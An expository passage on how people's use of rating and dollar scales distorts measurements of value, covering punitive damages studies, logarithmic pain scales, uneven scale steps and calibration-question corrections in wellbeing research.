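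Other evidence does show that people use dollars much as listeners use numbers to rate loudness. If people multiply every answer by a private unit, someone whose unit is ten times as large should give answers that average ten times as high and spread ten times as widely. In the punitive damages study, the correlation between a person's average award and the spread of their awards was .90, while on bounded scales this correlation is usually negligible.

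Giving people a modulus also reduces disagreement about money. Michael Saks and colleagues asked people to set compensation for pain and suffering, and told some of them the average award for that type of injury, the usual range, or the awards in four similar cases. Sunstein and colleagues report that awards varied far less among the people given this information. These people may have copied the figures, but they would have had less reason to do so if they already had a firm idea of the right sum.

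Even an irrelevant number can act as a modulus, the reference point people use to scale their answers. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people said whether they would pay more or less than a given amount to save 50,000 seabirds a year from oil spills, then named the most they would pay. The average was $20.30 among those first asked about $5 and $143.12 among those first asked about $400.

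It is still unclear how much of the difference between people's general levels is arbitrary, and Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the data to estimate it. If people who offer large sums care more or have more to spend, their answers should correlate with income or with other signs of concern for the environment. Kahneman and colleagues report that such correlations are usually low or absent. They also found no link between the size of a person's awards and how much importance the person attached to the company's malice or the victim's harm. But women gave both higher punishment ratings and somewhat higher awards on a logarithmic scale, which suggests that some of the difference is real.

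### Comparison and discussion

Asking someone about several cases cancels the private unit only if the unit and the feeling stay the same from case to case, and comparing cases can change the answers. In the punitive damages study, everyone judged their first case before seeing the others. People who could compare cases tended to rate the serious ones as more serious and the mild ones as milder than people who saw those cases alone.

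In another experiment, people's ranking of two cases reversed when they judged the cases together instead of separately. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein asked 114 people to set punitive damages for a faulty child-safety cap that had left a child badly hurt, for a business fraud, or for both. The compensation was $500,000 for the child's injury and $10 million for the fraud.

| | Median award for the injured child | Median award for the fraud |
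|---|---|---|
| People who judged one case | $2 million | $5 million |
| People who judged both | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |

Three-quarters of the people who saw both cases awarded more for the child. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that the comparison changed how outraged people felt. They reason that "very serious" might mean only "very serious for a fraud", but a dollar is the same in every context. This argument is hard to reconcile with their own theory, in which people have no fixed rate for turning outrage into dollars. People who saw only the fraud may have used the $10 million in compensation to set their unit, and dropped it once they had a second case to compare. Either way, we could not have used the answers of people who saw only one case to predict how people who saw both would rank them.

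Real jurors usually see one case, but they also discuss it with each other, which might lead them to agree on a sensible unit. Schkade and colleagues tested this in another study paid for by Exxon, with 3,048 people in Phoenix, Arizona, who formed 509 mock juries. The jurors first recorded their judgements privately, either in dollars or as a punishment rating from 0 to 8. Then they discussed the case in groups of six and tried to reach a unanimous verdict.

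Discussion made the dollar awards less predictable. In a case about a man who nearly drowned because of a badly built yacht, the median juror wanted to award $450,000 before discussion, but the median jury awarded $1 million. One jury whose members had privately chosen sums between $200,000 and $10 million settled on $50 million. Sunstein (2024), in *The outrage heuristic*, reports that 27% of dollar verdicts were at least as high as the highest sum any member had wanted beforehand. An early version of the study gave a figure of 21%. It also reported that discussion lowered small awards, whereas Sunstein reports that they rose too.

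The punishment ratings also moved, but in both directions. Juries usually settled on a higher rating than their median juror's when that rating was 4 or more, and on a lower one when it was below 4. Groups often move further in the direction their members already lean, which psychologists call group polarization. A severe jury can raise its rating by only a few points on a scale from 0 to 8, but it can raise a dollar award without limit.

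Schkade and colleagues admit that they have no independent way to determine the right award, so they cannot rule out that discussion improved the verdicts. But discussion clearly did not give different juries a common unit. Each jury may agree on its own rate for converting outrage into dollars.

### Forecasts as expressions of attitude

Yudkowsky extends the idea from awards to predictions. He asked people how long it would take to build human-level AI and got very different answers, including 500 years from a mainstream AI researcher. He thinks the researcher could not have worked this out from evidence and was instead reporting how difficult the problem felt. On a bounded scale, everyone would have marked "extremely hard". A number of years has no upper limit, so people make up a figure for extreme difficulty, which might be 50, 100 or 500, and put "years" after it. He thinks others are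 reporting how positive they feel about AI, with lower numbers for more positive feelings.

The punitive damages study supports this idea only indirectly. A forecast turns out to be right or wrong, but no fact about the world determines how many dollars a company deserves to pay. A year is also a fixed length of time, and forecasters can use evidence such as how long similar projects took. Two people whose forecasts differ by centuries may feel the same about the difficulty but hold different beliefs about the facts. Yudkowsky offers no data on forecasters beyond his own impressions, and the variety of their answers fits both explanations.

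The experiments with irrelevant numbers, which included questions of fact, provide better support. People who first considered whether the tallest redwood in California was more or less than 180 feet high gave an average estimate of 282 feet, and those who first considered 1,200 feet gave an average of 844. So people who are unsure of a fact can be swayed as easily as people naming a payment. But the people asked about the redwood knew they were estimating a height, and nothing in the result suggests they were expressing an attitude to redwoods.

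A direct test would be to ask the same people for several forecasts, such as the number of years until human-level AI, a cure for Alzheimer's disease and a working fusion power plant. If private units cause most of the disagreement, people should give very different numbers of years but agree fairly well on the ratios between their forecasts. If they disagree about the evidence for each technology, the ratios should vary widely too.

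## Whether equal steps on a 0–10 scale mean equal steps in value

A scale from 0 to 10 rules out answers like the $50 million jury award, but it also gives a person whose feelings differ a thousandfold in strength only ten steps to express them. That person may give the strongest ones similar ratings near the top.

Two simple reporting functions show what could happen. In both, r is the rating, v is the value the person holds, and a and b are constants:

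r = a + bv (linear)

r = a + b log v (logarithmic)

Under the linear rule, every point stands for the same amount of value, so the step from 9 to 10 is as large as the step from 2 to 3. Under the logarithmic rule, each additional point multiplies the value by the same factor. If the factor is 2, ratings of 2 and 3 might stand for 4 and 8 units of value, and ratings of 9 and 10 for 512 and 1,024, which makes the top step 128 times as large as the lower one. If the factor is 10, the top step is ten million times as large. The logarithmic rule never gives a value of zero, so it can't hold exactly on a scale where 0 means "none".

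### The case for compression

*Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2019) gives two examples of people who deal with severe pain treating their scales as logarithmic. Justin Schmidt, who let more than 80 species of insect sting him, scored the pain from 1 to 4 and says that each point is equivalent to about ten of the point below. People with cluster headaches, one of the most painful conditions known, use a scale on which a 10 is ten times as intense as a 5. If every point on that scale multiplies the pain by the same factor, the factor is about 1.6.

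Both scales come with their makers' instructions, so they are little evidence of how people use a scale when nobody explains it. Schmidt's rule that ten honeybee stings equal one harvester ant sting may also mix a rating of how much each sting hurts with a judgement about how many small pains add up to a large one.

Gómez-Emilsson, of the Qualia Research Institute, which studies consciousness, ran a pilot survey on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. He received 110 responses and discarded 13 that bots seemed to have written. The remaining 97 people named their three most pleasurable and three most painful experiences and rated each from 0 to 10. They also said how many times more pleasurable or painful the top experience of each kind was than the second. A quarter of them said their worst experience was at least four times as bad as their second worst.

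Gómez-Emilsson and Percy developed the idea in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023), which proposes that the most intense pleasures and pains are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest, and that they happen often enough to matter for policy. The paper appears to analyse the same 97 people as the pilot, so it is not independent support for the pilot's findings. The median answer to the "how many times" question was 2, for both pleasure and pain. Seven doublings give a factor of 128, so the researchers think a hundredfold range requires only a little extrapolation. However, the survey covered only people's strongest experiences, so the intensity of everything weaker has to be extrapolated.

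More direct evidence comes from comparing each person's ratings with the ratios they stated. Someone who rates their worst pain 10 and their second worst 8 implies, at face value, that the first was 1.25 times as intense. Most people stated a larger ratio than their own ratings implied (86% for pain and 88% for pleasure). The survey's scale put "no pain" at 0, but a linear scale could fit these larger ratios only if "no pain" were above 0. For example, if the worst pain was twice as intense as the second worst, ratings of 10 and 8 fit a straight line only when a rating of 6 means no pain.

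Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that the scale has a kink rather than being logarithmic throughout, with roughly equal steps up to about 8 or 9 and a wide range of experience above that. Their data provide little evidence about the lower part of the scale, because three-quarters of the people rated their worst pain at 8.8 or higher.

### Whether people can say how many times worse a pain was

All this depends on the stated ratios being more accurate than the ratings, and there are several reasons to doubt that they are.

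We know little about how comfortable the participants were with ratios. Gómez-Emilsson explains in his original account that he required "Masters" status, which is given to Mechanical Turk workers with a good record of completed tasks, for only 90 of the 110 responses. A later paper, *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, describes the participants as highly educated people with a master's qualification, apparently because this status was mistaken for a university degree.

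Gómez-Emilsson also acknowledges that his questions did not specify whether he meant the worst minute of someone's life or the worst month. The most common painful experiences were the death of a father (19 mentions), childbirth (16) and the death of a grandmother (13), and the most common pleasurable ones were falling in love (42) and the birth of a child (41). A woman who says that losing her father was ten times worse than breaking her arm may be comparing many months of grief with a few weeks of pain. The grief could have lasted ten times as long without being more intense at any moment.

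The phrase "how many times worse" also encourages people to answer with a whole number, and the smallest whole number that means "worse" is 2. People whose worst pain was only slightly worse would have to think of writing 1.1 or 1.2. The median answer of 2 may therefore mean little more than "clearly worse". Gómez-Emilsson and Percy recognise this problem and suggest that future surveys give examples so that people feel able to report small increases. They also worry that some people exaggerate, and that memories of an event may intensify or fade over the years.

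The order of the questions strengthens this argument. People gave their two ratings first, so anyone who wanted to seem consistent could have calculated the ratio from them. Most people still gave a larger ratio than their ratings implied.

The researchers also compared the answers with two simulations of people, one in which the intensity of experiences followed a normal distribution, or bell curve, and one in which it followed a lognormal distribution, where extreme values are much more common. The lognormal simulation matched the stated ratios better, whether each simulated person remembered 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences. But this comparison treats the answers as accurate. A few people exaggerating wildly would also produce a long tail of answers, so the good fit is no evidence that the intensity of experiences has a long tail.

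A deeper difficulty is that "ten times as intense" can be defined in more than one way. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy describe a thought experiment in which someone's pain rises from nothing by the smallest steps the person can notice, and the number of steps gives the intensity. But in *Review of Log Scales*, Gómez-Emilsson (2022) suggests that each noticeable step multiplies the pain by a constant. If the constant is 1.1, a pain 70 steps up is 70 times as intense as the faintest pain by the first definition and about 700 times as intense by the second. So whether someone is right to call one pain ten times as bad as another can depend on the definition.

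The second definition resembles Weber's law, the finding that people notice a change in a weight or a light only when it changes by a certain percentage. Plant (2024), in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, objects that such findings concern the link between a physical cause and the experience it produces, while the dispute over scales concerns the link between the experience and the rating. An experimenter who sees only the physical cause and the report can't tell which link is nonlinear. This is a good reason not to use Weber's law as evidence for logarithmic ratings. It doesn't refute Gómez-Emilsson, who sets out both possibilities and argues for one of them on other grounds, but his case then depends on those grounds.

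### The case for equal steps

Plant thinks that people who want others to understand their ratings have good reason to use equal steps. He starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's view that conversation is cooperative, and that speakers try to say things so that listeners will interpret them correctly. He adds an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York if they could not communicate with each other. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station. People chose it because they expected the stranger to think of it too.

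A researcher can learn from a happiness rating of 8 only if the researcher and the respondent interpret it in the same way. Steps on a scale can be unequal in countless ways, and the researcher cannot guess which one the respondent has in mind. Equal steps are the obvious choice, because people already know them from height, weight and distance. Plant expects people to choose the ends of the scale in the same way, with 0 and 10 as the realistic limits of whatever they are rating.

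Plant is describing how it would be rational to answer, and he accepts that this does not prove people answer that way. A greater weakness is that his two rules, equal steps and realistic limits, conflict if the realistic range is very wide. Suppose the worst realistic pain is 100 times as intense as a mild headache. If the worst pain is a 10 and the steps are equal, the headache is a 0.1, and most of the pains people feel fall between 0 and 1. People who want to distinguish a headache from a toothache would have to abandon one of the rules. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng expects them to abandon equal steps, using the middle of the scale for everyday differences and the ends for enormous ones. Plant's argument works best if the range is fairly narrow, and Gómez-Emilsson and Percy deny that it is.

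Plant also reviews experiments and finds no evidence that many people use strongly non-linear scales. Oswald asked people to mark their height on a line from "very short" to "very tall", and their marks rose almost linearly with their measured height. But height varies too little to show how people rate things that differ a hundredfold. Bernard van Praag asked people to place phrases from "very bad" to "very good" on a scale from 1 to 1,000, and they spaced the phrases roughly equally. This shows only that people use words and numbers in matching ways, and they could compress strong feelings in both.

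A third piece of evidence comes from Alan Krueger and David Schkade, who asked people about their feelings twice, two weeks apart. The typical change between the two answers was about the same size at every level of happiness. Plant argues that this would be surprising on a steeply logarithmic scale, because the same change in happiness would move a very happy person's rating much less than an unhappy person's. His argument assumes that happy and unhappy people's moods vary by the same amount. If mood swings grow in proportion to happiness, a logarithmic scale would produce the same pattern.

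Researchers can also check ratings against what people later do. Kaiser and Oswald found that the less satisfied people say they are with their job or home, the more likely they are to leave it, and that the relationship is close to a straight line. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that the chance of leaving need not rise in proportion to the feeling. They add that job satisfaction may cover a narrower range than pleasure and pain do.

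### Measuring the steps

Kaiser and Lepinteur set out to measure the steps themselves in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*. They needed a way to express how uneven a scale is, and defined

C = (standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring points) / (largest standard deviation the gaps could have)

C is 0 if the gaps between adjacent ratings are all equal. It is 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale, so that every rating below it means one thing and every rating above it another. C was estimated in four ways with 1,268 British adults.

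| Test | What people did | C |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Half rated their satisfaction with life as usual, and half did so after a request to treat the steps as equal | 0.105 |
| Height | Rated their own height from 0 to 10, then gave it in feet and inches | 0.111 |
| Weight | Rated their own weight from 0 to 10, then gave it in stone | 0.151 |
| Sliders | Moved sliders to show how far apart the points on the satisfaction scale were for them | 0.105 |

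In the first test, the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, so both groups should have been about equally satisfied on average. Any difference in how their answers spread over the scale would therefore show how far people depart from equal steps when they aren't asked to use them. In the last test, 42% of people said their steps were equal.

It is hard to judge from the number alone whether a C of 0.15 is large. The table below gives C, calculated from the formula, for several rules on a 0–10 scale.

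| Rule | Size of the step from 9 to 10 compared with the step from 2 to 3 | C |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | The same | 0 |
| Kinked, with 8 to 10 covering as much as 0 to 8 | 4 times | 0.25 |
| Tenfold every five points, as on the cluster headache scale | 25 times | 0.38 |
| Doubling every point | 128 times | 0.51 |
| Tenfold every point | 10 million times | 0.89 |

A logarithmic rule with a C of 0.15 would make the step from 9 to 10 only about three times as large as the step from 2 to 3. The measured values are therefore strong evidence against doubling with every point, at least for the things these people rated, but weaker evidence against a kink. Kaiser and Lepinteur treat values of C below 0.15 as plausible and 0.30 as a cautious upper limit, and the kinked rule in the table falls below that limit. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy recommend the kinked rule as a check on policy research that averages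 people's ratings.

The four tests found similar amounts of unevenness, but in different parts of the scale. In the prompt test, the points from 0 to 4 covered slightly more satisfaction than the higher points, the opposite of compression at the top. In the height test, the points from 8 to 10 covered more than the others. Some of the measured unevenness may be noise, since C can't fall below 0 and random errors in the gaps push it up.

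Kaiser and Lepinteur argue that four methods this different are unlikely to all be biased towards equal steps. This is persuasive for ordinary levels of satisfaction, but none of the four tests involved very large differences. No adult is 100 times as tall as another, and most people's lives are not close to the best or worst possible.

### When stretching the scale reverses a comparison

Even a small departure from equal steps can affect comparisons of averages. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (2019) that stretching some parts of a scale, without changing the order of the answers, can reverse almost any published finding about happiness.

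Suppose two people in one group both rate a policy 5, and two people in another group rate it 2 and 7. The first group has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. But if value doubles with every point, so that a rating of r stands for 2^r units of value, the ratings of 5 stand for 32 units each, and the ratings of 2 and 7 stand for 4 and 128. The averages are then 32 and 66, so the second group values the policy about twice as much.

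This example uses a steep curve, but a much gentler one could also reverse the ranking. The two groups tie when the two steps from 5 to 7 together cover as much value as the three steps from 2 to 5. Each upper step need only be one and a half times as large as each lower one, which is possible with a C of about 0.05, less than Kaiser and Lepinteur found in any of their tests. A bigger difference between the groups is harder to reverse. If their ratings are {8, 8} and {2, 9}, the single step from 8 to 9 has to cover as much value as the six steps from 2 to 8, and C must be at least 0.25.

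Some comparisons between group averages can't be reversed by stretching the scale. To identify them, we can work out what share of each group gave each rating or a lower one. If one group never has the larger share, and has a smaller share for at least one rating, its average will always be higher. Ratings of {5, 5} and {2, 5} pass this test, because the second group has a larger share at or below 2, 3 and 4, and the shares are equal everywhere else. Ratings of {5, 5} and {2, 7} fail, because the second group has a larger share at or below 2, but the first has a larger share at or below 5. Researchers can apply a similar test to more complicated statistical analyses by repeating the analysis at every cut-off and checking that the effect always has the same direction.

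Passing the test guarantees the order of the recorded answers, but not quite the order of the values behind them. Bond and Lang also point out that two people who both mark 10 may differ greatly, which the recorded answers don't show. To check how much this matters, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked people for their exact position within the point they had chosen. The finer answers barely changed the estimated effects of income, unemployment and other circumstances. However, these answers came from the same bounded scale, so they could not show whether people's feelings range far above its top.

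Plant replies that Bond and Lang showed what would follow if scales were strongly uneven, but not that people use them that way. The strength of this reply depends on how easily real findings can be reversed. Kaiser and Lepinteur repeated the analyses in 73 economics papers on wellbeing, which contained 28,522 estimated effects. About 60% of these effects could change direction under some stretching of the scale. With C below 0.15, stretching could reverse 18% of them, or about 25% according to a June 2026 revision of *Measuring the Unmeasurable*. Many of the vulnerable effects were small or uncertain. Mild stretching reversed almost none of the statistically significant effects that the papers' conclusions relied on.

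The same analysis is much less reassuring about the relative sizes of effects. Nine of the papers estimated the effects of both unemployment and household income. Assuming equal steps, unemployment lowered wellbeing by an average of 0.39 standard deviations and multiplying income by about 2.7 raised it by 0.16, so unemployment had about 2.4 times the effect. If C can be anything up to 0.15, the average effect of unemployment could be between 0.28 and 0.45 and the average effect of income between 0.11 and 0.17. Dividing the extremes gives ratios from about 1.6 to 4.1. When Kaiser and Lepinteur calculated the ratio for each paper and then averaged the ratios, the average could be anywhere from about 0 to 10.

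Mildly uneven steps are a small problem when a study only asks whether unemployment makes people less satisfied. They become a serious one when the aim is to estimate how much extra income would make up for being unemployed. A value learner has to make this kind of estimate whenever it trades one good against another.

### Ratings that depend on what else is on the list

So far, the argument has assumed that each person has a single reporting function and keeps to it. According to range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s, the rule changes with the other things the person is rating. People compromise between two principles. They place an item according to how far it lies between the lowest and highest items they have seen, and they also place it according to its rank, which spreads crowded items apart. If w is the weight on the first principle,

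rating = w × (position in the range) + (1 − w) × (position in the ranking)

where both positions run from 0 to 1. Multiplying the result by 10 puts it on a scale from 0 to 10.

Imagine that a person rates five charities, which save 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 lives, and gives the two principles equal weight.

| Lives saved | Position in the range | Position in the ranking | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
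| 2 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The three lives between the first charity and the fourth add 3.9 points, and the next 96 lives add only 6.1. The person may value every life equally, with the curve coming from the four small charities on the list, but a researcher who saw these ratings would probably conclude that the person compresses large numbers. If the three middle charities saved 97, 98 and 99 lives instead, the first 96 extra lives would add 6.1 points and the last three would add 3.9, so the same person would seem to compress small numbers.

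The punitive damages study found an effect of this kind, since people who could compare cases rated the serious ones as more serious and the mild ones as milder. The theory may also partly explain the result of the height test. Few people are very tall, so the ranking principle would make the top few points cover a wide range of heights. Kaiser and Lepinteur found this pattern but did not test this explanation for it.

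If the theory is right, we can't measure someone's reporting function with one list of items and then use it to interpret their ratings of a different list. The function may be more stable for questions about life satisfaction than for most others, because people compare their lives with much the same memories and acquaintances each time. A survey about charities or wildlife supplies many of the comparisons itself, so whoever writes the list affects the shape of the function.

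### Everyday differences and extreme ones

The evidence for roughly equal steps and the evidence for compression come from different parts of the scale, so both could be correct. For everyday satisfaction, steps seem close enough to equal to show which of two groups is better off, unless the groups are nearly level or the distributions of their answers cross. For extreme pleasure and pain, a pilot survey of 97 people suggests compression, but we have no good estimate of how strong it is.

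Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose a way to improve estimates of how many times better people's best day was. People would say how many fairly pleasant days, rated 5 to 7, they would replace with bland days, rated 2 or 3, to have one more day as good as their best. They may find this easier than stating a ratio directly, but their answers would depend on how they weigh a short intense experience against a long mild one.

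Ratings of values may be more like ratings of extreme pain than ratings of life satisfaction, because the quantities can differ so widely. The bird study described 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 deaths. If someone cares about every bird equally and rates saving 200,000 birds a 10, equal steps would require them to rate saving 20,000 a 1 and saving 2,000 a 0.1. On a form that accepts only whole numbers, the 0.1 would become a 0, the same rating as saving none. If they give the 2,000 birds a 6 because a 0 seems heartless, they are not using equal steps for this question, even if they do when rating their own life.

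## Differences between people in how they use the same scale

Two people who both use equal steps can still give different ratings to something they value equally. One may give higher numbers throughout, which is a shift. One may also spread the same values over more of the scale, which is a stretch. The simplest reporting function that allows for both is

r = a_i + b_i·v

where i stands for the person. A larger a_i raises all of a person's ratings by the same amount, and a larger b_i widens the gaps between them. The private units that people use on dollar scales are the special case in which a_i is zero and only b_i varies.

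Two hypothetical people, Ruth and Tom, each rate a plan for a park and a plan for a library on a scale from 0 to 100. Ruth stays near the middle of the scale and follows the rule r = 40 + 0.2v, while Tom uses the whole scale and follows r = v.

| | Value of park | Value of library | Rating of park | Rating of library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 80 | 20 | 56 | 44 |
| Tom | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
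| Average | 60 | 40 | 48 | 52 |

The park is worth more to Ruth and Tom on average, but the library gets the higher average rating. Ruth expresses a difference of 60 as 12 points, while Tom expresses a difference of 20 as 20 points, so his opinion counts for more. Ruth's shift doesn't affect which one gets the higher average, because it raises both of her ratings equally. It would matter if we compared her rating of the library with Tom's rating of the park, since her 44 stands for half as much value as his 40.

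### Questions with the same answer for everyone

A researcher who sees only Ruth's ratings cannot tell whether she cares little about the difference between the plans or just avoids the ends of the scale. Calibration questions can separate the two, because their correct answer is the same for everyone. Suppose Ruth and Tom rate the darkness of two grey circles whose true levels are 20 and 80. Ruth answers 44 and 56, and Tom answers 20 and 80. Two answers are enough to work out each person's rule:

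b = (answer for the darker circle − answer for the lighter circle) / (80 − 20)

a = answer for the lighter circle − 20b

For Ruth, b is 12/60 = 0.2 and a is 44 − 4 = 40. For Tom, b is 1 and a is 0. Reversing the rule gives the value behind any other rating:

v = (r − a) / b

If they both rate a new cycle path 52, Ruth values it at (52 − 40)/0.2 = 60 and Tom values it at 52.

This calculation assumes that each person's rule is a straight line, that people use the same rule for cycle paths as for circles, and that the circles look equally dark to both people. Even if all this is true, a small rating error can change the result a lot. If Ruth marks the darker circle 50 instead of 56, her b falls to 0.1, her a rises to 42, and the cycle path comes out at 100 instead of 60.

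### A test with 3,358 people

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, used calibration questions to correct answers about happiness, anxiety and other aspects of life. They surveyed 5,970 Americans on Mechanical Turk and kept the 3,358 who passed strict quality checks and answered the main questions about their background. Each person answered 33 questions about wellbeing and 18 calibration questions on a slider from 0 ("Lowest level possible") to 100 ("Highest level possible").

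Nine of the calibration questions were visual. People rated the darkness of circles, the curviness of lines and the size of a region on an imaginary continent. The researchers avoided anything with an obvious physical measure, such as the percentage of a circle that is shaded, and anything that people might see as good or bad. For the other nine questions, people read descriptions of situations, such as having a good or poor memory, and rated that part of their life as if the situation were their own. The questions came in groups of three, one each at a low, medium and high level.

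People's answers to the visual questions correlated only weakly with their wellbeing ratings (0.12). For the described situations, the correlation was 0.39. These situations may better capture how people rate their lives. But people may also fill in missing details from their own lives, as the instructions told them to. Happy people would then imagine happier situations, and the correction would remove some real differences in happiness along with differences in scale use. Questions about other people's lives, which did not include this instruction, gave nearly identical correlations, so the instruction alone does not explain the difference.

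The true level of a circle's darkness on such a scale is unknown, so Benjamin and colleagues used the respondents' average answer instead. A corrected rating therefore estimates what the average respondent would have answered. If everyone compresses large values in the same way, the corrected ratings are still compressed.

People differed a lot in both shift and stretch. The standard deviation of the shift was about 8 points. The stretch averages 1 by definition, and for 95% of people it was between 0.4 and 1.6, so Ruth's 0.2 would be unusual. If the average person rates two things 20 points apart, someone with a stretch of 0.4 would rate them 8 points apart, and someone with a stretch of 1.6 would rate them 32 points apart.

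Even so, scale use explained much less of the variation in people's answers than error did. Correcting for both reduced the variance of life satisfaction from 662 to 274. Across the four main wellbeing questions, about four-fifths of the reduction came from removing errors in individual answers and the rest from correcting scale use. If the same split holds for life satisfaction, scale use accounts for about 12% of its original variance.

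The true share is probably higher, because the correction covers only the habits a person applies to every kind of question. In a follow-up survey, 701 people answered 388 calibration questions on 60 topics, and these general habits accounted for about three-fifths of the differences in scale use. If the same is true of wellbeing questions, scale use as a whole accounts for roughly 20% of the variance in life satisfaction answers. These estimates also assume that people's answers about their wellbeing contain as much error as their calibration answers, an assumption the researchers could not check directly.

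### Which comparisons changed

Differences in scale use distort a comparison between groups only if the groups use the scale differently on average. Age, income, education and other background characteristics explained 7% of the variance in the shift and 14% of the variance in the stretch. Correcting for scale use therefore changed most comparisons of life satisfaction very little, but it changed several comparisons of anxiety more. The table shows some of the differences between groups, in points, after accounting for the other characteristics. A higher score for "no anxiety" means less anxiety.

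| | Life satisfaction, uncorrected | Life satisfaction, corrected | No anxiety, uncorrected | No anxiety, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years older, at the average age | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Married | 9.7 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| Unemployed | −8.3 | −9.2 | −7.7 | −7.0 |
| College degree | 2.1 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Each step up in religious attendance | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

None of these differences changed direction, but the apparent link between religious attendance and lower anxiety shrank by half, and the link between attendance and life satisfaction by about a sixth.

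The reason is that a shift and a stretch can partly cancel out. Each step up in religious attendance (from "Never" towards "More than once a week") went with a shift of 0.66 points, measured at a level of 60, and a stretch smaller by 0.04. The average was about 54 for "no anxiety" and about 67 for life satisfaction, so the false difference from scale use is

No anxiety: 0.66 − 0.04 × (54 − 60) = 0.90

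Life satisfaction: 0.66 − 0.04 × (67 − 60) = 0.38

People who attend more often give higher numbers and also use less of the scale. Both habits raise their ratings below 60, but above 60 the narrower range pulls the ratings back down. So we cannot correct a group's ratings by estimating how generously it rates one thing and subtracting the same number of points from all its other ratings.

As a check on the method, people also rated their own height from 0 to 100 and reported it in feet and inches. If ratings matched measurements perfectly, someone one standard deviation taller than average would rate their height one standard deviation above average. The figure was 0.49 standard deviations before correction and 0.85 after. For weight, it rose from 0.40 to 0.91. Some of this improvement comes from removing random error from the spread of the ratings, so it overstates how much correcting for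 scale use helped.

Benjamin and colleagues advise against correcting a single person's answers, the kind of correction shown in the example of Ruth. Even with 18 calibration questions, the typical uncertainty in a person's stretch was 0.27, almost as large as the real differences between people (a standard deviation of 0.29). Dividing by such an uncertain number can produce absurd values. Benjamin and colleagues instead estimate averages, variances and correlations for many people at once. Scale use also changes over time, so a person's old calibration answers may not fit their new ratings. Over about seven weeks, 89% of the variance in the stretch persisted, but only 55% of the variance in the shift did.

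### Objections to the correction

The Unjournal commissions experts to publicly evaluate research. In its *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), both evaluators, Caspar Kaiser and Alberto Prati, scored the study 95 out of 100 overall. Their criticisms are mostly about whether the method would work elsewhere.

Prati is mainly concerned about the number of calibration questions. A large survey might have room for two or three, and he thinks even two could be a burden. Two is the minimum for estimating both a shift and a stretch. In simulations by Benjamin and colleagues, group estimates improved with sample size at the normal rate if each simulated person answered at least three calibration questions. But the simulations mostly tested statistical problems, and using fewer questions also makes the result depend more on whether those questions suit the topic.

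Kaiser, who also worked on measuring how uneven the steps of rating scales are, wants to see the method tested in other countries and in more traditional surveys. He also wants it compared with the usual statistical model for this problem, which estimates where each person places the boundary between one answer and the next. His most basic concern is that no single calibration question may satisfy all the assumptions. People are more likely to agree on the darkness of a circle than on how good a described life is, but they are more likely to rate a described life the way they rate their own. He considers it good news that the life satisfaction results changed only slightly, if this holds up in better samples.

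The researchers welcomed the evaluations but did not answer them point by point, because they were still revising the study. They said they would consider how few calibration questions are enough. In November 2025, The Unjournal said the revised version was forthcoming and would include new data from the Understanding America Study, a large representative sample.

Barrington Leigh (2024) found that some respondents use only the bottom, middle and top of the scale, so their answers do not fit a straight line. If such a person rounds to the nearest of 0, 50 and 100, every value from 25 to 75 becomes a 50, and no shift or stretch can recover the differences between them. This habit is related to how comfortable people are with numbers, so it can also distort comparisons between people with more and less education.

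Fabian, Pountney and Brett (2024) are more pessimistic. They interviewed 100 people in the UK at length about how they arrive at a life satisfaction rating. The interviews supported earlier evidence that the ratings measure something real, but also revealed widespread, severe and non-random differences in how people use the scale. Interviews can uncover habits that apply only to life satisfaction, which questions about circles and lines would not reveal. But 100 interviews are too few to estimate precisely how much those habits distort comparisons between, say, married and unmarried people.

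### Labels that mean different things to different groups

Many surveys label the points on a scale with phrases such as "weak" and "very strong". These labels help only if they mean the same thing to everyone. The psychologist Linda Bartoshuk studied people whose sense of taste differs for genetic reasons. Supertasters experience tastes much more intensely than nontasters, but both groups may call a drink "very strong" because each person compares it with the other tastes they know. Bartoshuk likens the labels to marks on an elastic ruler, which keep their relative spacing while the whole ruler stretches to fit a person's experience.

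For example, suppose the strongest taste a supertaster knows has an intensity of 100, the strongest a nontaster knows has an intensity of 50, and both use "very strong" for anything around 80% of their maximum. Both would call a drink "very strong" if its intensity was 80 for the supertaster and 40 for the nontaster, so a survey would find no difference between them. If another drink has an intensity of 60 for the supertaster and 40 for the nontaster, the nontaster gives it the higher rating even though the supertaster tastes it more intensely.

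Magnitude matching avoids this problem by asking people to compare the taste with an unrelated sensation, such as the loudness of a tone. They rate both on one common scale of intensity. If b_i is the person's private unit, then

rating of drink / rating of tone = (b_i × intensity of drink) / (b_i × intensity of tone)

Dividing a person's taste rating by their loudness rating cancels out the personal unit they used for both. If supertasters and nontasters hear equally well on average, a difference between the groups in this ratio reflects a difference in taste. Bartoshuk and her colleagues found that supertasters match tastes to louder sounds than nontasters do. Researchers can compare pain in the same way, as long as the groups do not differ in the sensation used as the standard. Loudness would be a poor standard for comparing pain in young and old people, because many people lose hearing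 as they age.

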